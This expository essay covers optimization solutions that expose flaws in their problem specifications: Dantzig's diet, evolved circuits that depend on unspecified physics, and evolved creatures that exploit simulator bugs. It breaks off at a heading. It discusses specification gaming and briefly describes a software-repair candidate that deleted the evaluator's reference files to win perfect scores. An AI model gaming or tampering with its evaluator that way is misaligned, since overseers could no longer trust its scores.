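# Optimized solutions that reveal flaws in their own problem specification

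## What does it mean for a solution to reveal a flaw in its problem?

In optimization, people write down a goal and some limits, and a computer searches for the option that best meets the goal within those limits. Sometimes the written problem differs from the one people had in mind. Its best solution may then be useless or even dangerous, although the computer has made no mistake, and examining that solution can show what was missing from the problem. Engineers and mathematicians have encountered such cases since at least the 1950s. Later examples include electronic circuits found by computer search in the 1990s and, by 2026, AI-written programs and machine-checked proofs.

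One of the earliest examples is a diet. George Dantzig, an American mathematician, formulated linear programming in 1947 to mechanize military planning. He told his interviewer Irv Lustig, in *George Dantzig*, that a linear program is "a system of linear inequalities, plus a linear form to be ...". The inequalities are the constraints a plan must meet, and the linear form, or objective function, gives each plan a number to maximize or minimize. The first large test of the simplex method, Dantzig's method for solving such problems, was to find the cheapest mix of 77 foods that met nine nutritional requirements. Nine clerks with desk calculators took about 120 man-days to reach an answer of $39.69 a year.

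In the early 1950s Dantzig moved to the RAND Corporation in California, and his doctor told him to lose weight. As Dantzig (1990), in *The Diet Problem*, recounts, he decided to let a computer choose his meals. He limited himself to 1,500 calories a day. Saving money did not interest him, but hunger did, so he set out to maximize the feeling of fullness, and he measured fullness as the weight of a food minus the weight of the water in it. Data on over 500 foods went onto punched cards and into RAND's IBM 701. Write xⱼ for the daily amount of food j, and wⱼ, hⱼ and cⱼ for its weight, water and calories per unit. Let aᵢⱼ be its content of nutrient i, and bᵢ the required amount of that nutrient. The problem was then roughly this:

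maximize Σⱼ (wⱼ − hⱼ) xⱼ

subject to Σⱼ cⱼ xⱼ ≤ 1,500, Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ ≥ bᵢ for every nutrient i, and xⱼ ≥ 0.

Dantzig's first optimal diet sounded odd but edible to his wife Anne until he reached the last item, 500 gallons of vinegar. She laughed, and he looked for the mistake. His data source listed vinegar as a very weak acid with zero water content, so each pound counted as a full pound of filling food. Vinegar is nearly all water, so it should have counted for almost nothing. Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food and took it off the list instead of correcting the figure.

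The next day's run produced a plausible menu plus 200 bouillon cubes. Dantzig dissolved four of them in a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit it out. He asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements didn't limit salt, and the doctor said a limit was unnecessary because most people had the sense not to take too much. Dantzig capped bouillon at three cubes a day, which he describes as the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming. The third run's menu included two pounds of bran a day. After he capped bran, the fourth run replaced it with two pounds of blackstrap molasses. Anne then put him on her own diet, using some ideas from the menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

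Dantzig published this nearly forty years later, and his figures vary, though the exact amounts hardly matter to the story's point. In the interview with Lustig, the vinegar comes to "a couple of gallons", he tries five cubes in a cup, and the cap is two cubes a day. The 200 cubes appear in both versions.

It matters that the answers were absurd and not just slightly off. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, observed that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer will often set the others to extreme values. Dantzig put no limit on salt anywhere in his problem, so nothing kept the amount down. Linear programs also favor large amounts of a few foods because the four-hundredth gallon scores as much as the first. If a linear program with m constraints has an optimum, it has one that uses at most m foods, so a few foods in bulk can do at least as well as a varied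 diet. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* finds that extreme values are likely when optimization drives the measured variables to unusual values, but less obviously so when those variables need only reach plausible ones. In the second case, a flawed problem could return an answer that looks normal, and the flaw could go unnoticed.

### Goal, specification and search

Dantzig wanted to lose weight without going hungry. He also wanted to avoid poisoning himself, though he had no reason to say so. Both were part of his *intended goal*, which is what the people posing a problem want, whether or not they have written it down. The *specification* is the written problem, including the objective, the constraints, and the model or conditions under which candidates are scored. Dantzig's specification therefore included his table of water contents as well as his calorie limit. A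 problem is *misposed* if some solution can satisfy the specification while failing the intended goal. A *loophole* is a way to score well under the specification without achieving that goal.

Few specifications capture a whole goal. Dantzig told Lustig that before linear programming, military planners relied on hundreds of ground rules, and a typical one was to ask General Arnold which alternative he preferred. Dantzig replaced the rules with a single objective function and counted this among his main contributions. The change made planning computable, but it also removed the general, who could have rejected an absurd plan for a reason nobody had written down. The doctor's remark about salt illustrates the same gap, because people who write nutritional requirements assume their readers have a sense of taste.

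An *optimizer* is any procedure that searches many candidates for the one that scores best under the specification, and the *evaluator* is the program or measurement that scores them. In the diet problem, the optimizer was the simplex method and the evaluator was little more than a weighted sum. Many of the best-known misposed problems come from work with another kind of optimizer, the *evolutionary algorithm*, whose evaluator can be a simulated world or a laboratory instrument.

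*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains how an evolutionary algorithm works. The programmer represents each candidate, such as a controller for a legged robot, as a data structure and starts with a population of them, often random ones. The evaluator tests every candidate and scores it with a fitness function, which might measure how far the robot walks before it falls. The algorithm discards the low scorers and makes new candidates from the high scorers, either by copying them with small random changes or by combining parts of two. This cycle repeats, sometimes for thousands of generations. Most random changes are harmful, but copying preserves the few that raise the score. The procedure never requires an account of why a candidate works, so it can produce a circuit or program that nobody designed and nobody can yet explain.

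That leaves two ways to examine the result. *Checking* means using a fixed procedure to confirm that a finished solution meets stated conditions, without needing to know why it does. A clerk could check the vinegar diet by adding up its calories and nutrients, and with some more algebra could confirm that no permitted diet scores higher. *Understanding* means knowing why a solution works and which conditions it depends on. Someone who understood the vinegar diet could explain that it scores well because of a zero in the water column, which is also the flaw in the problem.

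### The right answer to the wrong problem

Bad results often have a more ordinary cause, a failed search. If the IBM 701 had stopped early on a mediocre menu, a longer run would have helped, but no amount of extra computing would have helped with the vinegar. Ng's *Machine Learning Yearning* gives a test for telling the two situations apart, using machine translation as the example. The test compares the score of a translation that people know to be good with the score of the one the system returned. If the good translation scores higher, the scoring function ranked the pair correctly and the fault lies in the search. Otherwise the fault lies in the scoring. A sensible day's food weighs a few pounds and 500 gallons of vinegar weigh about two tons, so the vinegar scores far higher on Dantzig's measure of fullness, and the fault lies in the scoring. However, the test requires a good answer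 to compare with, and people often turn to an optimizer because they don't have one.

Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added this mistake to the two kinds of error in hypothesis testing and described it as "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". In one of his cases, an engineer brought a statistician a list of 19 particle sizes, from 25.6 down to 0.7, and explained that his method could not register anything smaller. He asked how to estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution from a sample with its lower end missing. The statistician gave him a reprint on truncated normal distributions, which answered that question. But the 19 numbers were diameters set by the timing of the engineer's measurements, not a sample of particle sizes. He had let particles settle in a liquid and calculated the percentage larger than each diameter. Those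 percentages were his data, and they called for a different method.

The engineer discovered the error because one of his computed values fell far outside the range of a table in the reprint. He checked his arithmetic, found no mistake, and reluctantly returned to the statistician. Only in this second, longer conversation did the statistician learn how the measurement worked. Without that stray value, Kimball writes, the error might easily have gone unnoticed indefinitely, "as do many others". In another of his cases, there was no suspicious value, and the error came to light when a researcher happened to meet his adviser at a seminar, thanked him for a formula, and mentioned what he had actually measured.

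George Box, quoted in Significance's *Deluded data science*, said that going from the real problem to the stated one is the big approximation, and going from the stated problem to its solution is the small one. John Tukey thought an approximate answer to the right question was far better than an exact answer to the wrong one. The statistician David J. Hand says these remarks have never entirely convinced him, and an exact answer does have at least one advantage. Because Dantzig could trust the simplex method to find the optimum, he knew to look at the problem and its data when the optimum was ridiculous. With a rough solver, he could not have told whether the problem or the search was at fault.

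A strange answer can still be a good one, however. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title term for behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and they attribute it to the specification rather than the learning algorithm. They compare such behavior with Move 37, a pivotal move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol and that surprised human experts. They place both on one spectrum and say that they have no objective way to distinguish them. The difference depends on what the designers wanted, part of which is never written down.

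### Where the flaw can lie

A flaw can be in the operating conditions, the model of the world, the objective or constraints, the evaluator's code, or, for proofs, the formal statement. Asking what the people who posed the problem would have to fix helps locate it.

Operating conditions are easy to leave out of a specification. Few specifications mention room temperature or the individual piece of hardware, but a solution can come to depend on both. Lehman and colleagues describe a circuit with this dependence, which the researcher Adrian Thompson evolved on a single chip.

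The model of the world is the facts, data or simulated physics used in place of reality to score a candidate. Vinegar's zero was a fault in this model. Lehman and colleagues also describe physicists who supplied a well-vetted energy model for carbon, hoping for a new low-energy molecule, and got back an arrangement with every atom at the same point. Krakovna and colleagues think such assumptions are more likely to be details that never occurred to the designer than beliefs the designer held.

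Even with flawless data, Dantzig's problem would have lacked a limit on salt, which is a fault in the constraints. His objective was also doubtful, because it used dry weight to measure fullness. An evolved lens system in the collection by Lehman and colleagues beat two earlier families of designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was over 20 meters thick. The system met the formal specification because nobody had thought to rule out a lens of that size.

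Sometimes the intended measure is sound but the program that computes it is faulty. In one experiment on automatic software repair, the evaluator compared each candidate program's output with the ideal output stored in a set of text files. One candidate deleted those files, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to it and every other candidate.

When the solution is a proof, the flaw can be in the formal statement of the problem. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, is software that checks every step of a proof of a formally written statement. If that statement does not match the intended mathematical statement, an error called *misformalization*, the proof can be flawless but prove the wrong thing.

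A real case can involve more than one of these places, and people can choose where to make the repair. Dantzig could have corrected the water content for vinegar in his table, but he deleted vinegar instead, which fixed that day's menu and left the rest of the table unexamined. His cap on bran worked even less well, because molasses replaced the bran in the next day's menu. The carbon physicists changed their model to keep atoms apart, but the next result violated another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

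### The claim about understanding

Every working engineer has at some time solved the wrong problem and noticed only afterwards, according to Geer in *Getting the Problem Statement Right*. A narrower claim is that people often discover a misposed problem only because someone understands a solution to it. A checker who works from the same specification as the optimizer misses whatever that specification omits, so a solution that depends on the omission passes. Someone who asks why the solution works may find the condition it depends on and recognize that nobody meant to allow it.

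The diet example counts against this claim. Anne Dantzig could laugh at the vinegar menu without understanding how it came about, because she knew what a supper looks like. Her husband later traced the vinegar to the zero in his data. People may therefore notice that something is wrong without understanding the solution, but still need to understand it to find out what. A menu is also unusually easy to read. Few people can look at a circuit's wiring or a long program and see that it is absurd.

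For each case, then, one has to ask whether the solution would have passed checking alone, and the answer depends on which conditions the checker has. The vinegar diet passes every constraint Dantzig had written, but it would fail a limit of ten pounds of food a day, even if the clerk applying the limit knew nothing about water content. Somebody has to think of that limit, though, and Dantzig, who knew his problem as well as anyone could, thought of his limits on bouillon and bran only after he had seen the menus.

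## How did evolved circuits come to depend on physics nobody had specified?

Dantzig's computer scored each menu from a table of foods, so a menu could do well only through figures that somebody had typed in. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex in England began to evolve electronic circuits without any such table. They ran each candidate circuit on real hardware and scored it on its measured behavior. Researchers call this *intrinsic* hardware evolution, to distinguish it from evolution in a simulation. The hardware's small imperfections, its temperature, its power supply and the other equipment in the room could all affect a score, so a circuit could come to depend on any of them.

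### A hundred cells and two tones

The best-known of these circuits dates from 1996. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with a grid of logic cells that software can rewire by writing to the chip's memory. His chip, the Xilinx XC6216, had 64 rows of 64 cells, and he let the algorithm use a 10 by 10 corner. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbors with a simple logical function and could pass signals across itself. Each cell took 18 bits to configure, so a string of 1,800 bits described a complete circuit. No setting could damage the chip, so the algorithm could try any string.

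The circuit had to tell apart two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, each supplied as a square wave, a voltage that switches regularly between low and high. Its output had to be 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor acting as a timer, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, so the circuit had to distinguish periods roughly 100,000 times longer than the response time of its parts, and many people thought it couldn't be done.

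The algorithm started with 50 random strings. For each one, a desktop computer reset the chip, loaded the string and played ten half-second tones, five at each frequency, in random order. An analog integrator, a device that adds up a voltage over time, recorded the circuit's output during each tone. Write iₜ for the reading at the end of tone t, and S₁ and S₁₀ for the sets of 1 kHz and 10 kHz tones. The score was

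fitness = (1/5) · | k₁ Σ iₜ (over t in S₁) − k₂ Σ iₜ (over t in S₁₀) |

This is the difference between the circuit's average outputs for the two tones. Because of the absolute value, either tone could produce the high output. Thompson chose the constants k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973 by experiment so that a plain connection from input to output would score zero. Their ratio implies that such a connection gave readings about 0.7 percent higher for the slower tone. Without the correction, useless circuits scored well enough from this small difference that the search got stuck on them.

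Thompson also had to reward partial success. In earlier experiments the evaluator registered only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and logical 1, and those runs failed. The integrator detected much smaller improvements, which the algorithm could accumulate. In each generation the algorithm kept the best circuit unchanged and bred the other 49 from high-ranking parents, with an average of 2.7 random bit changes per string. Testing a candidate took five seconds, and the whole run took two to three weeks.

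The best of the initial random circuits put out 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the leading circuit was more or less copying its input to its output. By generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, and over the next thousand generations it passed through waveforms that, in Thompson's words, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". A logic gate is a small group of transistors whose very high amplification normally drives the output to one of two extremes. Digital designers follow rules that keep the output at those extremes, so that they can treat the gate as pure logic. The fitness formula did not enforce these rules, and the evolving circuits used the voltages in between. The output looked perfect on an oscilloscope at generation 3,500, and the last rare spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. Thompson took the best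 circuit of generation 5,000 as his final result.

### Cells with no path to the output

To find out which parts of the circuit mattered, Thompson first traced every route by which a signal could reach the output. About half of the cells and wires were on none of these routes. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, clamped it to a constant 0 or 1, and measured the fitness again. If performance fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell clamped and tried another. Some cells had too little influence individually for the program to detect, but clamping all of them clearly reduced performance. In these cases Thompson watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for stray spikes.

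The circuit needed only 32 cells, and several of them had no connected path to the output. Clamping one of these cells in the top-left corner only added unwanted pulses or a slight delay when the tone changed, but clamping one at the bottom right severely degraded the circuit, even though none of its neighbors used the result of its logic function. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

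Thompson and his Sussex colleague Paul Layzell later found that the output changed only when the input fell from high to low. While the input was high, the circuit settled into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input's fall, the output was correct for the length of the pulse that had just ended. Something in the chip must have changed steadily during the pulse, but they could not identify it. The circuit failed in a simulation and again when they rebuilt it from separate small chips. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, attribute the timing to a subtle analog property, possibly parasitic capacitance, which is the unintended storage of charge in a chip's own structures. The role of the unconnected cells was easier to explain. They sat beside signal paths whose delays were critical, and altering those delays in a simulation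 caused similar faults.

The two researchers could therefore explain most of the circuit but not its central timing mechanism. Even this partial explanation suggested what the circuit might depend on. Thompson had reasoned in 1996 that if the circuit used interactions between neighboring components, it might fail on another chip whose components differed slightly, so he tried it on different silicon.

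### Other temperatures and other silicon

The chip's case had stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2°C throughout the run. Thompson heated it to 43.0°C with a nearby 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. Changes in temperature shifted the frequencies at which the output switched. The circuit had some margin, because at the original temperature the output was steady for every frequency tested above 4.5 kHz and every one below 1.6 kHz. At 43.0°C, however, the output for the faster tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time, and at 23.5°C the output for the slower tone likewise jumped to 5 volts. The circuit's only time reference was the behavior of its own components, which varies with temperature. It worked perfectly over the 10-degree range in which it had evolved, and Thompson thought nobody could reasonably expect more.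 According to Layzell (1998), in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, commercial chips usually have an operating range of around ±60°C.

Thompson then loaded the final population into a completely different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been fittest lost about 7 percent of its fitness, but a slightly different member of the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score. Thompson let evolution continue there, and it restored perfect performance within 100 generations. When he moved this new population back to the original corner, the fittest circuit again did worse, but another one behaved perfectly.

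Popular accounts are often more dramatic than Thompson's 1996 paper. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) says that the circuit uses 37 cells, that disabling any one of five disconnected cells destroys its ability to tell the tones apart, and that magnetic flux is the most likely explanation. Thompson's paper reports 32 cells and describes a severe effect for only one of the unconnected cells. The 2007 account also says that the circuit did not work reliably on other chips of the same type. That may well be true, but the paper left it as a question, having tested the circuit only on another region of the same chip.

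Part of the confusion goes back to Sussex. Layzell wrote in 1998 that the circuit "failed to work" on another chip or in another area of the same chip. His claim about the same chip is hard to reconcile with a loss of 7 percent, unless he counted any departure from a perfectly steady output as failure. In their joint analysis, he and Thompson said only that the circuit performed worse on a second chip.

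Whether the circuit's reliance on unspecified physics counts as a flaw depends on its purpose. Thompson had deliberately removed the usual design rules to see what evolution could do with the physics of silicon, and by that standard the experiment succeeded. If the goal had been a design that a manufacturer could load onto thousands of chips, the specification would have been flawed, because it covered only one corner of one chip in one room. As a remedy, Thompson proposed scoring candidates under more of the intended conditions. He planned to test each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages. He returned to robustness in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998) and, with Layzell, in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). His apparatus, the "Evolvatron",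 exposed candidates to a range of controlled conditions during evolution.

Xilinx then discontinued the chip. Its successors were of little use for this work because manufacturers stopped publishing the format of the configuration files and began to encrypt them. Evolution at this level largely stopped until other engineers worked out the format for a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used that chip to repeat some of the early experiments. To measure how much supposedly identical chips differ, they first designed a simple oscillator by hand, a ring of cells that trigger one another in turn, and loaded it onto four chips of the same model in the same room. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6 percent. Digital designers normally avoid the effects of such differences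 by making every part of a circuit wait for a clock signal.

Whitley and colleagues then evolved an oscillator without a clock, following an experiment Thompson published in 1995, and copied the best one to three other chips. Two of the chips produced no measurable output. The third produced a signal at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency from the original chip's. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to 0 volts, and the normal signal returned once the chip had cooled. After refrigeration at 7°C, the circuit took several minutes to start working. These effects are much larger than a 7 percent loss of fitness, though the task, chip and measure were all different. The team was also rerunning the tone discriminator experiment, which takes far longer.

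### The evolved radio

Thompson's circuit did what its score was meant to reward, as long as conditions stayed the same. Some of the circuits Layzell evolved a few years later scored well without doing their task at all. He had built a test bed, the evolvable motherboard, with about 1,500 electronic switches that could connect plug-in components in almost any arrangement. Unlike an FPGA, it let him attach instruments to the inside of a circuit. He wanted to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal. Engineers usually set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor and a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so he gave the algorithm ten transistors and no capacitors.

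The computer sampled each circuit's output 20 times, at intervals of 100 microseconds. In Bird and Layzell's account, a is the average amplitude of the output, f is its average frequency, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among the samples. The constant k converts a frequency into a voltage. The score was

fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|), if f > 60 Hz

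fitness = a, if f ≤ 60 Hz

The second term in the upper line is largest when the average frequency is exactly 25 kHz and every sample has the same frequency. The 60 Hz limit was meant to keep the evaluator from counting mains hum as oscillation, because the British mains supply alternates at 50 Hz. Layzell had therefore already anticipated and excluded one outside signal that could leak into his circuits.

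Layzell rewarded amplitude on its own to help the search get started, giving credit for any output signal, even noise. A network of transistors oscillates only under precise electrical conditions, which random wiring almost never produces. In preliminary trials he had rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of actual oscillation, which left evolution with no partial successes to improve. Thompson had faced the same difficulty when his evaluator accepted only clear logical outputs. His partial credit led gradually to full success, because the score could reach its maximum only if the circuit separated the tones. Layzell's formula, however, also rewarded circuits that amplified a signal from somewhere else.

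Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1 percent of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Other circuits also scored well, but when Layzell examined them with an oscilloscope, he saw weak signals of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits seemed to be amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The test used only 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart, and the signals were steady enough over those 2 milliseconds to score well.

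A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current, and nobody had supplied either. The motherboard's printed copper tracks served as the aerial. They led to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. Layzell had intended the switches to connect components and the tracks to carry signals between them. When someone brought a hand close to many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose and stayed high until the hand moved away or the person was grounded. Bird and Layzell cite this as further support for their explanation, because a circuit with a very high input impedance would react this way to the charge on a human body.

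The specification didn't require the circuit itself to generate the signal, or the signal to stay regular for longer than 2 milliseconds. The failure of Thompson's circuit showed up only in another laboratory or at a different temperature, whereas a radio wasn't an oscillator even in the place where it had evolved and scored well.

A milder version appeared in the modern experiments. Whitley and colleagues scored their oscillators by counting how many times the output rose past 2 volts in one second. The fitness was 1/|f − n|, where n is this count and f is the desired frequency. The best circuit reached the maximum fitness in the run, but its output stayed at a high voltage and dipped at irregular intervals, and each recovery from a dip counted as a pulse. In repeated measurements the frequency was off by as much as 100 Hz. The formula depended only on the number of pulses in a second, not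 on their spacing. Whitley and colleagues suggest that the one-second test may have been too short to enforce a steady rhythm, among other possible explanations.

### The oscilloscope and the soldering iron

Circuits that worked correctly could also depend on equipment that nobody regarded as part of them. In an earlier experiment with the motherboard, Layzell had evolved a NOT gate, a circuit whose output is high when its input is low, and vice versa. After about 2,500 generations, the circuit behaved almost perfectly on the oscilloscope. It should not have worked, because it had no connection to the 0-volt line. Current was reaching 0 volts through the oscilloscope, whose input has a resistance of 10 million ohms. The circuit stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope. It worked in a later simulation that represented the oscilloscope as a plain resistor, which confirmed the explanation.

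This kind of dependence is easy to miss because connecting an oscilloscope to test the gate also supplies the missing part. But the gate did not rely on the quirks of individual components, since it scored almost the same when Layzell swapped its transistors for others.

The real oscillators were more sensitive. Bird and Layzell report that replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30 percent. They never worked out exactly how these circuits kept time. A simulation that included all the parasitic capacitance they expected to find did not oscillate, and they suspected that the programmable switches contributed.

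Some of the oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench from the mains. The circuits apparently reacted to tiny disturbances in the supply voltage, even though the laboratory had good power supplies and extensive filtering. If Layzell loaded such a circuit onto the motherboard again, it worked with the iron on or off, but it failed if he set the programmable switches in a different order from the original one. Bird and Layzell think that the circuit needed some initial condition, such as a stored charge, that only a particular sequence of switching produced. A circuit's specification normally lists which switches are closed, but not the order in which they were closed.

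### The case for letting circuits use everything

The Sussex researchers saw these dependences as more than failures. Thompson argued that conventional design wastes much of what silicon can do. To design a circuit like his on paper, an engineer would have to solve equations for the electrical and electromagnetic interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it. Because that is impractical, engineers divide a system into parts, restrict how the parts may affect one another, and repeat the process at higher levels. These restrictions make a circuit understandable but exclude behavior that might have been useful. An evolutionary algorithm that scores measured behavior does not need them. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that his circuit took up far less silicon than a human designer would need, though he admitted that a brilliant designer might prove him wrong.

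The comparison isn't quite fair to human designers, who have to make circuits that work on every chip. Layzell gives an example of how this requirement adds components. The amplification factor of a common transistor, the BC109, varies between 200 and 800 from one specimen to the next. An engineer who knows a specimen's factor can build an amplifier with it using two external resistors, but the amplifier will fail with a different BC109. An amplifier that works with any BC109 needs about four times as many external components. Evolved circuits may therefore use few components partly because they lack this kind of robustness.

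Layzell also found that a population could be more robust than its best member. In another experiment he evolved a NOT gate that used eight of the ten available transistors and failed if he unplugged any one of the eight. But whichever transistor he removed, at least one of the 50 circuits in the final population still scored above 75 percent of the maximum. This resembles what happened when Thompson moved his population to another part of the chip. Layzell suggested that evolved circuits might be portable if manufacturers supplied a whole population and let each device use the member that suited it.

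In *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, Bird, Layzell and colleagues describe constraining evolution as a trade-off. Constraints can make the circuits more robust, but they also remove the possible advantages of unconventional design. They count the radio among these advantages. The motherboard had no built-in sensor for radio waves but acquired one from parts meant for other purposes, much as the small bones of the mammalian ear developed from parts of the jaw.

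Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had formed its own sensor in this way. In 1958 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask placed platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulfate solution and passed a limited current between them. Threads of iron grew where the current flowed and dissolved where it did not. Pask rewarded useful behavior with more current, which allowed more growth, and in about half a day he had trained the dish to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. Pask was deliberately training a sensor, whereas Layzell had asked for an oscillator, so Layzell's radio did not solve the problem he had set, even though it was a remarkable sensor.

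Bird and Layzell saw value in the radio, which also led them to doubt simulation as a way of evolving new sensors. To simulate a sensor, a programmer has to specify which features of the environment exist and how each affects the components. Nobody can simulate everything, so programmers include what they believe is relevant. Layzell's circuits could pick up the computers in his laboratory only because the computers were really there, and a programmer simulating ten transistors would have had no reason to include them.

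## How do optimizers exploit errors in simulators?

A simulation can leave out effects that matter, as Bird and Layzell warned, but it can also contain effects that don't exist in reality. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers usually simulate anyway because a physics simulation often runs much faster than real time, so an evolutionary algorithm can get through many more generations than it could with real hardware. But simulators only approximate motion, force and energy, and a design can score well because the approximation errs in its favor.

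Engineers normally test a simulator on familiar designs, where they can compare its output with measurements. Good agreement there is weak evidence about the designs an optimizer will return, because the optimizer doesn't pick designs at random. Write a design's score as s = q + e, where q is its true quality and e is the simulator's error. The error may average zero over all candidates, but a large positive error is one way to get a high score, so the top scorers tend to have one. Suppose that q and e vary independently, follow normal distributions with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e, and average zero. The expected error of a design with score s is then

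E[e | s] = s · σ_e² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

If σ_e is half of σ_q, about a fifth of the winner's apparent advantage is error. An engineer could accept that, since the winner would still be a good design. The results are much worse when a simulator's errors are tiny for almost every design but enormous for a few strange ones, because error can then make up nearly the whole score of those few.

### A spring that gains energy

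Even a weight on a frictionless spring can behave this way in a simulation. Let x be its position, v its velocity and −ω²x its acceleration, where ω is the frequency of the swing in radians per second. The computer advances the motion in time steps of length h. The explicit Euler method, the simplest way to do this, treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each step:

x′ = x + h v

v′ = v − h ω² x

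The energy per unit of mass is E = ½(v² + ω²x²), and for a real frictionless spring it never changes. In the simulation, the energy after one step is

E′ = ½[(v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)²] = (1 + h²ω²) E

The terms −2hω²xv and +2hω²xv cancel, and the terms that remain can only add energy. Each step therefore multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)², wherever the weight happens to be. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, the effect depends heavily on the frequency:

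| ω (radians per second) | Energy factor per step | Energy factor after 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0001 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 1.25 | about 5 billion |

A programmer who tested the simulator on slow movements would see an error of about one percent per second. The same code is useless at ω = 50, only about eight swings per second. Even with a time step one-tenth as long, the energy would grow about 12-fold every second.

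Friction or drag makes the fault harder to notice. If drag slows the weight at a rate cv, each time step of length h multiplies the energy, on average, by 1 − hc + (hω)², where ω is the angular frequency of the swing. With h = 0.01 seconds and c = 5 per second, the factor is 0.96 at ω = 10, so the swing dies away much as it should. At ω = 50 the factor is 1.20, and the swing grows. Slow swings therefore look realistic, but above a certain frequency the arithmetic adds more energy than drag removes.

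### Twitching swimmers

In the early 1990s, the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that had access to this kind of free energy. The creatures were made of rigid blocks connected by joints, and a small neural network controlled the forces at the joints. The bodies and networks evolved together. To simulate water, Sims turned off gravity and added drag on every moving surface. He scored the creatures on swimming speed.

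Lehman and colleagues recount that his simulator first used the Euler method, which worked well for typical motion. But errors could accumulate during faster motion, and some creatures propelled themselves at unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. A limb that moves rapidly back and forth has a problem similar to a spring's. The simulator keeps applying the old velocity and acceleration for a moment after they should have changed, so the limb overshoots.

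Sims's rules for muscles may explain why the parts were small. In the version he published in 1994, a joint's maximum strength was proportional to the cross-section of the blocks it connected, while a block's mass grew with its volume. Halving every dimension of the blocks therefore doubled the joint's strength relative to their mass, so they could change direction faster.

In the published simulator, a Runge–Kutta method, which evaluates the forces several times within each step, replaced the Euler method. The simulator also estimated its error and shortened the step when necessary. For the spring at ω = 50 and h = 0.01, a classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta step loses about 0.02 percent of the energy, whereas an Euler step adds 25 percent.

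Evolution also exploited a bug in the collision code that threw a creature into the air when it knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims includes some of these failures in a video of "bloopers". Other creatures gained speed on land by falling over, but that was a fault in the scoring, because the simulated fall was physically sound.

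### Small bodies and long time steps

Evolution increased ω in Sims's creatures, and in a later experiment with soft robots it increased h. *Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) evolved robots made of up to 1,000 small cubes, or voxels, in a 10 by 10 by 10 grid. Some voxels swelled and shrank by 20 percent in a regular cycle, like muscle, and others were passive. A robot's score was the distance its center of mass moved in ten cycles. Each run evolved 30 robots for 1,000 generations.

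Lehman and colleagues describe an exploit from this work. To save computing time, the simulator estimated the longest safe time step for each body. It gave shorter steps to bodies with more cells, on the assumption that they were less stable. Evolution produced bodies of only a few cells, which received long steps. Within one such step, a robot's lowest cells could pass through the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them back up, which gave the robot energy that its muscles hadn't produced. The tiny robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

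A cell moving downward at speed v can sink as far as vh into the ground in one step of length h. If the corrective force is proportional to the depth, as with a spring of stiffness k, it can supply up to ½k(vh)² of energy, so a step ten times as long could supply 100 times as much.

The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot, and changed how the program calculated the time step. Raising the minimum size alone would have blocked the shortcut that evolution had found, but it would have left the faulty collisions in place. The more basic mistake was letting a robot's design determine how accurately the program evaluated it.

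Small winners would not always have looked suspicious, because one variant of the published experiment gave small bodies a legitimate advantage. In that variant, Cheney and colleagues multiplied the distance by 1 − n/1,000, where n was the number of voxels.

### A braking force too large to count

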